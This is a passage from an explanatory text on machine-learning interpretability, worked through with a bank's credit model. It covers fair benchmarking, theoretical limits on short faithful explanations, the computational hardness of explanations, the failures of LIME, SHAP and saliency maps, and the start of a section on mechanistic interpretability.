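The average accuracy gap over 51 tables gives the bank an idea of what to expect, but the gap on its own data could be zero or several times as large. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models and carefully measuring the improvement from more complex ones. For this comparison, the bank should give every model the same records and inputs and score them all with the measure in its accuracy target, which for its loans is the cost of errors per 1,000 applicants.

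The bank should compare several interpretable models, such as logistic regression, a scorecard, a small tree and an EBM, with opaque ones, including both well-tuned boosted trees and a recent foundation model. Leaving out the foundation model could hide most of the accuracy gap. The bank should also set size limits for the interpretable models before it starts. Otherwise, tuning may select an EBM that scores well but has hundreds of pair terms, too many for anyone to read.

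Each model that needs tuning should get the same tuning effort. A fair method is TabArena's, which tries the same number of settings for each model and scores each setting by cross-validation. It divides the training data into eight parts, trains the model on seven and scores it on the eighth, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. Erickson and colleagues found that using a single validation set instead made all the models look worse and favoured those that already combined several models.

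Unequal tuning can reverse a result. The developers of IGANN, another additive model, reported that it could outperform EBMs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that EBMs were often better, and attributed the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow EBMs any pair terms. A bank makes the same mistake if its data scientists spend a month on the neural network and an afternoon on the EBM. The models should also get the same data, so if an analyst adds a column for "different currencies" to help the EBM, the opaque models should get it too.

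The bank then tests the finished models on its most recent year of loans, which played no part in training or tuning. Suppose it has 5,000 such loans, and the best EBM costs 404 units per 1,000 applicants while the foundation model costs 384. The two models make different mistakes on only some of the loans:

| Type of borrower | Only the EBM is wrong | Only the foundation model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
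| Repaid | 200 | 160 |
| Defaulted | 16 | 10 |

A missed default costs ten units, so the foundation model saves 40 units on good customers and 60 on defaulters. That is 100 units on 5,000 loans, or 20 per 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about 21 per 1,000, mostly because the result depends heavily on 26 defaulters. The foundation model is probably better, but the bank can't rule out that the EBM is just as good. Both models' errors cost less than the bank's limit of 450 units, even after allowing for uncertainty in each score.

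Repeating the comparison with a random split of all the years is worthwhile. If the foundation model is much more accurate than the interpretable model on the random split but only about as accurate on the latest year, its extra accuracy may have come from patterns that did not last. One year could be unusual, so a bank with long records should test several years in turn, each time training only on earlier loans.

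If a large gap remains, the bank can look for its cause. An analyst might list the loans that only the foundation model got right and notice that many are long-term loans in a foreign currency. Adding a column for that combination could let the EBM learn the pattern. The bank would then need to compare the models again on loans the analyst has not seen, because a column chosen to fix errors in one test set will almost always improve the score on that set.

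## Why an accurate model of a complex task has no short, complete explanation

If the opaque model is still clearly more accurate after all this work, the bank may want to keep it and publish a few pages describing exactly what it does. Some models can't be described exactly in so few pages, because their behaviour contains more information than the pages can hold.

### How many bits a rule needs

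Suppose a loan form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and a rule assigns each completed form an approval or a refusal. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to fill in the form. An arbitrary rule could assign either result to each one, so writing it out takes one bit per completed form, or about a million bits. A printed page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, holds 24,000 bits, so the full list would fill about 44 pages.

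Some rules have a much shorter description, such as "Approve if at least 12 answers are yes." The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a rule f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the rule's answer for every input. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another.

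Few rules have short programs. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, notes that there are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, and each computes at most one rule. So at most 2^24,001 of the 2^1,048,576 possible rules for the loan form have a program that fits on one page, and nearly all the others need close to 44 pages. A different notation could change which rules fit on a page, but the same limit on their number would apply.

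Training tends to find regular patterns, so trained models aren't arbitrary rules. The counting argument proves that some rules have no short description, but the bank's model may not be one of them.

### A simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao treats an explanation as a second rule, g, that imitates the model f. By the *complexity gap theorem*, if g is simpler than f, meaning that K(g) is smaller than K(f), then the two differ on at least one input. (Rao's version allows for a small constant that depends on the programming language.) The proof is short:

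1. Suppose g gives the same output as f on every input.
2. Then the shortest program for g also computes f.
3. So K(f) is no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

This is true of every model, but it follows almost directly from the definition and doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. An explanation that is wrong about one possible application form in a million may be good enough for a bank, especially if no applicant ever submits that form.

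Rao's proof gives a stronger result for rules chosen at random. Almost all of them are so irregular that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full list is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For nearly every rule on 20 questions, then, no explanation of seven pages or less gets more than three-quarters of the forms right. Rao states the result for explanations almost as long as the full list, but that can't be true, because an explanation that listed the correct answers for 60% of the forms and answered "no" to the rest would be wrong on only about 20%.

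Most real models are smoother than this. If similar applicants get similar forecasts, someone can divide the possible applicants into cells and give one forecast per cell. Ten intervals per input gives 1,000 cells for three inputs and 10^20 for 20 inputs. Rao points out that far fewer cells can be enough if real cases fill only a small part of the space, for example when 1,000 inputs vary in only about ten independent ways. An explanation that covers only applicants very similar to one person may need just one cell, so a local explanation can be short even when no accurate global one is.

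Rao concludes that regulation cannot combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error. But the proof uses worst-case error, so one wrong answer to a yes-or-no question counts as total failure. The argument doesn't apply to a regulator who accepts explanations that are right 99.9% of the time. Rao also suggests that Article 13 of the EU AI Act may impose contradictory requirements on complex models. This seems doubtful, because the article doesn't require an error-free copy of the system.

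### Accuracy, length and faithfulness

The complexity gap theorem applies to one particular model, which might be more complicated than its task requires. A different model, equally accurate, might have a short explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that for some tasks no accurate model does. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[length of explanation] ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

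X is an input, Y is the correct output, and E is the average over the cases the system meets.

Q(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output. Its negative logarithm, the *log perplexity*, is a penalty measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit if the probability is 1/2, and 10 bits if it is 1/1,024. A more accurate model has a lower average penalty.

The explanation must be *completely faithful*, which here means that a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probability for every possible output to any desired precision. The inequality allows a separate explanation for each input. A global explanation would have to be at least about as long as the longest of these.

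C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X. The terms left out are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof relies on data compression. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to give likely outputs short codes and unlikely outputs long ones. The code for the correct output takes about −log₂ Q bits. The explanation and this code together form a program that produces the correct output, so their combined length must be at least C(Y | X). Suppose the correct answer to a question is a page of text that no program shorter than 20,000 bits can produce. If the model gives that page a probability of 2^−5,000, the penalty is 5,000 bits, so a completely faithful explanation must be at least about 15,000 bits long.

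Suzuki and Wang conclude that an accurate model of a complex task cannot have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They use length as a proxy for interpretability, since nobody can understand a text too long to read. A model's published weights, for example, are a completely faithful explanation. A model with 7 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, but at 8 bits each its weights come to 56 billion bits, or more than two million pages. By their estimate, a person reading day and night can read about 4 billion bits a year, so the weights would take 14 years. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

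### When the inequality has force

The inequality requires a long explanation only when the model can predict the output well but no short program can produce it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recite a statute. A good model gives the correct text a probability close to 1, so the penalty is almost zero, and the explanation has to contain about as much information as the statute. But a request for a short story has countless good answers. Even an excellent model has to spread its probability among them, so its penalty alone may be large enough to satisfy the inequality.

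Suzuki and Wang prove that C(Y | X) can exceed the unavoidable penalty by any amount, but their example is an artificial task with a single, incompressible output. They only hypothesize that the difference is large for the tasks people give to language models. Their evidence is that no program generated good text until very large models arrived. No calculation can settle this, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is at most the program's length, but no general method can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

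The statute example also shows that the length of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. A lawyer who has a copy of the statute needs only to be told that the chatbot recited section 12. In the inequality, such background knowledge affects the constant, which depends on the length of the program that interprets the explanation. If that program contains a law library, the constant may be so large that the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation.

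Length is also an imperfect measure of whether people can understand something. A network that learns chess by playing against itself can have a fairly short description, because anyone with its training code and the same random numbers could rebuild it exactly. But reading that code would not explain why the network plays one move rather than another. Conversely, an aircraft's maintenance manual can run to thousands of pages, and engineers can still use it by looking up the section they need. Neither example contradicts the impossibility result, which requires only some upper limit on length, but that limit may be far above the few pages the bank had in mind.

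### A loan decision carries one bit

For a single loan, the inequality sets no useful limit on the length of an explanation. The outcome is either default or repayment, and a program that prints one of those words is very short whatever the applicant's record contains. C(Y | X) is therefore never more than a small constant, and even a blank explanation satisfies the inequality. The same is true of a model that sorts photographs into ten categories. The inequality does constrain explanations of systems that write text or generate images, whose outputs may run to thousands or millions of bits.

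The bank could treat a list of 10,000 applications as one input and the list of their outcomes as one output. The explanation would then have to cover all 10,000 forecasts at once. C(Y | X) could be as high as about 10,000 bits, but the inequality still doesn't require a long explanation if a simple model does nearly as well as a complex one. The four-parameter formula, together with a code for the outcomes based on its forecasts, is a program for the whole list, so C(Y | X) can't be much more than their combined length. Suppose the thousand trees' penalty is 0.01 bits lower per loan than the formula's, or 100 bits lower over the list. Apart from the small terms, the inequality can't require an explanation of the trees to be more than 100 bits (about a dozen characters) longer than the formula.

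An exact description of the trees might still take dozens of pages. But the bank may be able to find a short explanation that matches the trees for 98% of past applicants, since neither theorem rules one out.

### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the much stronger claim that no set of readable rules can match a language model. If someone could fully explain such a model, Cheng argues, they could write its behaviour as a complete set of readable rules. That would be an *expert system*, a type of program popular in the 1980s, in which engineers encoded specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Because expert systems have proved much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that the models' valuable abilities are precisely the ones that rules can't capture.

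The history shows only that the rules people managed to write were weaker, and better ones may exist that no specialist could have written down. A language model is itself a list of exact instructions that a computer follows, so a matching set of rules exists, but it has billions of entries.

Cheng answers that skill is continuous and if-then rules are not. In an ancient Chinese story, Cook Ding carves an ox well by adjusting the angle of his wrist to the gap between the bones, the force of the last cut and many other things, all of which affect one another. On this view, no list of rules could capture the skill, however long. But engineers use equations to describe continuous quantities that affect one another, and people can read some of those equations. Also, language models run on digital computers, which store every number with limited precision.

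Even if nobody can explain a whole model, some of its valuable abilities may have simple explanations. Addition, for example, is useful, and schoolchildren learn a complete rule for it. Cheng could reply that older software could already add, so this is not why people want language models. But that reply makes the claim nearly true by definition, because "valuable" then means whatever nobody had managed to write rules for.

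Cheng also cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem as a reason a language model can't fully explain itself. That theorem limits which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from describing itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code.

Decades of work on hand-written rules produced nothing that writes as well as a language model, so a short rulebook for one is unlikely to appear soon. Cheng accepts that partial and local explanations are still worth having because they can reduce the most dangerous blind spots.

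### Explanations that take too long to find

A short explanation of a single decision may exist, but a computer could take impractically long to find it. Researchers study this by choosing a precise question about a decision and working out how the time needed to answer it grows with the size of the model.

Two common kinds of explanation are sets of inputs. A *sufficient reason* is a set that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A *contrastive reason* is a set whose values could be changed to reverse the decision. At the 30% cut-off, the bank's formula refuses the applicant with a five-year-old account, a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments. A large enough change to any one of these inputs would lead to approval, so each is a contrastive reason by itself. But no two of them guarantee a refusal. For instance, the formula would approve anyone with the same debt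 ratio and late payments whose account was at least 10.5 years old. The only sufficient reason is therefore the whole record, which is a correct explanation but of little use to the applicant.

Another question is how much of the credit for an output belongs to each input, as measured by *Shapley values*. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) brings together old and new results on these questions. In the table, "efficient" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Intractable" means no method can be efficient in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

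| Question about one decision | One linear model | One decision tree | Many trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee it? | Efficient | Efficient | Intractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set that could reverse it? | Efficient | Efficient | Intractable | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Efficient | Intractable | Intractable | Intractable |
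| What are the Shapley values? | Intractable | Efficient | Intractable | Intractable |

In a linear model, each input affects the score separately. To find the smallest set of inputs that could reverse a refusal, a computer works out how far each one could lower the score, ranks them, and takes them from the top until the total is enough. In an ensemble, the effect of one input depends on others. The methods that Bassan and colleagues describe go through combinations of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations, but the bank's thousand trees have 16^1,000, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Smaller trees don't remove the problem if there are still many of them, so a few deep trees are easier to explain in this sense than many shallow ones. With linear models, most of these explanation problems become intractable when just two models are combined by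 voting.

The table also shows that questions about a model may be hard to answer even when people can read the model. *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a question about a single decision tree that probably could not be answered quickly even with quick answers to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about other models usually called interpretable.

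EBMs do fairly well. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that the first three questions in the table can be answered efficiently for additive models if each input has a limited number of possible values. EBM software normally meets this condition because it stores each curve as a lookup table. Under the same condition, Shapley values can be computed efficiently for the model's score, but they are intractable for its yes-or-no decision unless the model's weights have low precision. These results cover models with one curve per input, so an EBM with pair terms may be harder to explain.

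An explanation that only has to preserve the decision, say, 95% of the time can be shorter but harder to find than one that must guarantee it. To find a guaranteed explanation for a decision tree, a computer can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest still guarantee the decision. It ends with a set from which no input can be removed, though not always the smallest possible set. This method fails with probabilities because adding an input to the explanation can make the decision less likely. Suppose a model refuses most people with high debt but approves most of those who also have an old account. For a refused applicant with both, adding the old account to an explanation that lists high debt lowers the probability of refusal given the listed facts.

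Adding an input never makes the explanation worse in this way when the effect is averaged over many people. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use this in *Unifying Formal Explanations* to show that the global version can be computed efficiently even for neural networks, while the version for a single decision remains intractable. The result holds for a fixed set of records, so the bank could find which inputs usually determine the model's decisions on its past applications, but the guarantee would not extend to new ones.

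According to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), nobody yet knows how hard it is to find the answer for many combinations of model and question. "Intractable" describes only the worst case, and programs that search efficiently through logical formulas can sometimes answer these questions for real ensembles. The bank avoids the difficulty in its refusal letter by considering changes to only two inputs. Debt ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and late payments from 0 to 20 give 2,121 combinations, and the bank can run the thousand trees on all of them in seconds.

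## Explaining an opaque model from its inputs and outputs

The bank can write its refusal letters by rerunning the thousand trees on changed records, but its staff also want to know which inputs led to a forecast and what the model does in general. Post-hoc methods try to find out by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Many produce a *feature attribution*, a score for each input's contribution to one output.

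### A simple model around one applicant

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the well-known method of fitting a small linear model near one case. To explain the refusal of the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.4 and two late payments, LIME generates several thousand similar records and runs the trees on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the forecasts, giving more importance to records closer to the applicant's, and reports the weight of each input.

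The user has to decide how close the made-up records must be to the case being explained. Suppose that, with the other inputs fixed, the trees forecast a 20% risk for debt ratios below 0.35 and a 45% risk above. If the made-up records have debt ratios from 0.2 to 0.6, LIME gives the debt ratio a large weight. If they range only from 0.36 to 0.44, the forecast never changes and the weight is zero. Both weights are correct for the records used. The user also has to choose how many inputs the linear model may include, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. In its test on artificial data, LIME was less stable than SHAP, the main alternative.

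### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings. If we switch the inputs one at a time from a baseline applicant's values to the real applicant's, each switch may change the output, by an amount that can depend on the order of the switches. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

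Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula for input i as

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline, which can be one applicant or many. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

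SHAP's scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the average baseline output. According to *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, SHAP's main theoretical attraction is that it is the only additive method that has this property, gives an absent input a score of zero, and never lowers an input's score when the model changes to rely on it more.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to try. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* explains that KernelSHAP tries only a sample of them and works on any model, while TreeSHAP quickly calculates exact values for tree ensembles. This is consistent with the finding that Shapley values are intractable for ensembles, which concerns the yes-or-no decision. TreeSHAP explains the score, which is a sum over the trees, so it can treat each tree separately.

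### Two rules with the same scores

Suppose one bank refuses applicants who have both high debt and late payments, and another refuses those who have either. An applicant with both problems applies to each bank, and the baseline is an applicant with neither. In the table, 1 means refusal:

| Inputs switched to the applicant's values | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | 0 | 1 |
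| Late payments | 0 | 1 |
| Debt and late payments | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each fraction in the formula is ½. The Shapley value of debt is

- "Both" rule: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- "Either" rule: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

Late payments also score ½ under each rule, so the two banks would send identical explanations. But if the applicant pays off the debt, only the first bank approves the loan, so nobody could tell from the scores what would change the outcome.

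The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline applicant has late payments but little debt, debt scores 1 and late payments score 0 under the "both" rule. Under the "either" rule both score 0, because the bank would have refused the baseline applicant too. This baseline does distinguish the two rules, but only because it happens to match the question of what would happen if the applicant paid off the debt.

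A bank that uses many past applicants as the baseline must also choose how to draw the missing values. If it draws them without regard to the known values, it may create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old account. If it draws them only from similar applicants, an input the model ignores can get a high score because it is correlated with one the model uses.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. In the loan example, the bank could report the effect of debt alone, late payments alone, and both together on the decision. That would distinguish the rules, but 20 inputs would form far too many groups to report.

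### Maps for images

For a neural network, software can calculate the *gradient*, or how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a photograph, this gives one number per pixel, which the software displays as a map. Calculating gradients requires access to the network itself. Gradients don't help with decision trees, because a tree's forecasts change in steps and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

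*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. *SmoothGrad* averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it works back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. *Grad-CAM* uses a late layer of the network to show which broad areas of the image raised the score for a category.

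*Integrated gradients* deals with inputs that have already had their full effect. It compares the image x with a baseline b, often a black image, and gives pixel i the score

(x_i − b_i) × (average gradient for pixel i on the straight path from b to x)

Suppose the output rises by the same amount as an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays constant. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output by 1. On the path from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½, and the score is 2 × ½ = 1.

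### Counterfactuals and global copies

A *counterfactual explanation*, such as the bank's refusal letter, describes a change that would have led to a different output. A search for such changes would show that the applicant needs to remove only one of the two problems under the "both" rule, but must remove both under the "either" rule. This distinguishes the two rules, which the Shapley values did not.

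A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates the whole opaque model. The bank runs the thousand trees on its past applications, then trains one small tree to predict their decisions instead of the real outcomes. Anyone can read the small tree, but it may be wrong about the decisions that matter most. If the bank refuses 15% of applicants and the small tree matches 95% of all decisions, the 5% it gets wrong could all be refusals, which would be a third of all refusals. ICO's *Task 3* warns that such tools are often imperfect approximations and that relying on them too much can mislead. It suggests making close agreement with the original model the main goal.

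### When attributions are no better than guessing

Suppose a model's only input is the debt ratio, its average forecast is 10%, and it forecasts 43% for an applicant with a ratio of 0.4. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the applicant's forecast and the average, so the debt ratio scores +33 percentage points. This positive score doesn't show that a higher ratio would raise the forecast, although people often assume it does. The score would be the same whether the forecast was rising, flat or falling at 0.4.

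*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers every method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

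Suppose an analyst uses only the scores to judge whether more debt would raise or lower the forecast near one applicant. Let p be the analyst's chance of being right about the hardest model in which the forecast rises, and q the chance for the hardest model in which it falls. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss would be right half the time in each case, so p + q would be 1. The proof allows any behaviour near the applicant and changes the model only further away, where some of the baseline cases lie, until the input gets whatever score the proof requires. The input can therefore get the same score in two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant.

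The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to allow such changes, such as neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It is also a worst-case result, so trained models might be easier to judge. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tables and three sets of images, training ten networks on each and explaining 20 test cases per network. They asked whether raising an input by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input.

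SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained. On images, every method performed close to random guessing. The experiments covered only small networks and two questions, but people often use attributions to answer those questions.

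Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. Their example tests whether a model responds to any of ten pixels where a watermark appears. If the output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The bank can quickly run the thousand trees that many times, so it has little reason to infer the answer from Shapley values.

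### Maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether image maps explain what a network has learned. A map that does should change a great deal when the learning is gone. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. They also tested smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

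Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this *randomisation test*. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after several blocks were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, so the outline can remain visible even when the gradient is noise.

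In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits, although the networks could not have learned from these labels what each digit looks like. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in such a map may wrongly conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

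Later work narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps looked different for a random network. A hospital should therefore run the test on its own network and scans, since a result on photographs of birds may not apply to them.

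### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed, for instance about which inputs mattered most or whether an input raised or lowered the risk.

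Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on gradients. They compared the 11 words that each method ranked as most important to a network that sorts news by topic. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the words had the same position in both lists. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

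These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value divides up the difference from a baseline. But people use them as rival answers to the same question. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that they did not know. A bank could deliberately report whichever explanation looks best.

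Choosing SHAP doesn't end the disagreement, because SHAP has many versions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight that differ only in the baseline, and none was best on every measure. The version that concentrated its scores on the fewest inputs was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly. In 3,735 case reviews, some by professional fraud analysts, no version reliably improved the accuracy of people's decisions.

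A model can also be built so that these methods report harmless reasons for its decisions.

### Credit for inputs unrelated to the outcome

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points and is equally common at all ages, while normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age. A reading of 140 is normal for an 80-year-old but a sign of the disease in a 40-year-old. A good model subtracts half the age from the reading, so it needs age as an input, even though age alone gives no information about who is ill.

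In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call an input like age a *suppressor variable*. They report that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and many other methods assign importance to such inputs, and that counterfactuals may include them. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age could wrongly conclude that the disease is related to age, or distrust a model that is working well.

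A common check on attributions is to remove the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the model gets worse. Haufe and colleagues point out that this check would not reveal the problem, because removing age does make the model worse. The score for age is arguably faithful to the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the disease. Interpretable models have the same problem, since a linear model would also give age a nonzero weight.

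Counterfactuals can similarly be mistaken for claims about what would change the condition being predicted. If a model diagnoses a genetic condition from behaviour that the condition causes, changing the behaviour would change the diagnosis but not the genes.

### Matching the method to the question

Defenders of these methods can reply that most of the failures come from using a method for a question it was not designed to address. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves prove that the gradient reliably detects whether an output responds to small enough changes in an input. Suzuki and Wang also regard a simpler copy of a model as a legitimate kind of explanation.

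This is a good defence of the mathematics, but Haufe and colleagues object that the inventors of popular methods rarely state which conclusions a user may draw. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, did not define which inputs would be the correct ones to highlight. A bank therefore has to match each method to a question itself:

| Question | Suitable method | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
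| What change would have reversed this decision? | Counterfactual search | Whether the change would affect real repayment |
| Would a tiny change in this input affect the output? | Gradient | The effect of larger changes |
| What simple formula roughly fits the model near this case? | LIME | The model's behaviour further away |
| How can one divide the difference from a baseline among the inputs? | SHAP or integrated gradients | What would change the outcome |
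| Which area of the image raised this category's score? | Grad-CAM | What the network detected there |
| What simple rule roughly matches most decisions? | Surrogate model | Whether the rule fits a particular decision |

None of these methods can establish on its own that a model treats people fairly. If a hiring model gives weight to sex, it may be using sex to predict performance or removing an effect of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues explain that analyzing the model alone cannot distinguish these cases, because doing so requires knowing how the data arose.

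### Three checks before using an explanation

The bank should first test *stability*. It can explain the same refusal 20 times with different random samples, then with a different set of past applicants as the baseline, and finally with tiny changes to the applicant's record. If the main reason keeps changing, the bank shouldn't put it in a letter. Some change is legitimate when the forecast also changes, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the scores by the change in the model's output. Stability is not enough, because a method that always gave debt as the main reason would be perfectly stable.

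The *randomisation test* can detect that failure. Decision trees have no layers of weights to randomise, but the bank can shuffle the labels instead. It randomly reassigns the outcomes of its past loans among the borrowers, trains a new set of trees until they have memorised these false outcomes, and explains the predictions for the same applicants again. If the explanations hardly change, they can't depend much on what the real model learned about default.

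The hardest check is agreement with known answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that ordinary models have no true attribution to compare with, so researchers must create cases where they know the answer. One way is to run a post-hoc method on an interpretable model. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues did this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), using an explainable boosting machine trained on an American health survey of 442,067 people. The model's structure gave them the exact importance of every input.

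KernelSHAP ranked about 86% of input pairs correctly with 25 samples and about 93% with 500. LIME never exceeded about 81%, and only about six of the ten inputs it ranked highest were in the true top ten. Part of LIME's error may be because its weights measure something different from the model's importances. An explainable boosting machine is an easy case because it mostly adds up separate effects, so both methods could do worse on a model that combines many inputs.

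Another way to test an explanation method is to make a known change to the data and check whether the method detects its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small edit, and checked whether SHAP could identify which of a language model's internal features the edit had affected. SHAP's AUC was 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but 0.52, barely better than chance, when it removed something. A method can therefore pass one test of this kind and fail a very similar one.

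The bank can test explanation methods on records whose outcomes follow a rule it has chosen. It keeps the real applicants' data, so that the inputs are correlated as they are in practice, but changes the outcomes so that everyone with both high debt and late payments defaults and everyone else repays. It also adds a column of random numbers. After training the trees, it reruns them on changed records to confirm that they learned the rule, and then applies each explanation method. A method fails if it gives the random column a high score. A method intended for refusal letters also fails if it gives the same results when the bank repeats the test with the "either" rule.

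## Explaining a neural network from its internal workings

Comparing inputs with outputs works on any model, even one that a supplier runs on its own computers. If the bank has a neural network's parameters, it can also record the activity of every neuron between input and output and try to work out what the network computes. Researchers call this *mechanistic interpretability*. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, which develops tools for this work, points out that researchers have an advantage over biologists because they have complete access to a network and can repeat any experiment on it. Researchers still have to find out what the recorded activity means.

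The thousand-tree model is not a neural network, so these methods are relevant to the bank mainly for the language model that summarises its loan files, and for a tabular foundation model if it uses one.

### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

An obvious first step is to list the inputs that most activate a single neuron. These inputs often seem unrelated. A neuron in InceptionV1, an early network for recognising photographs, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

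The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern of activity across several neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three kinds of debt:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1 | 0 |
| Car loan | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Overdraft | −0.5 | −0.87 |

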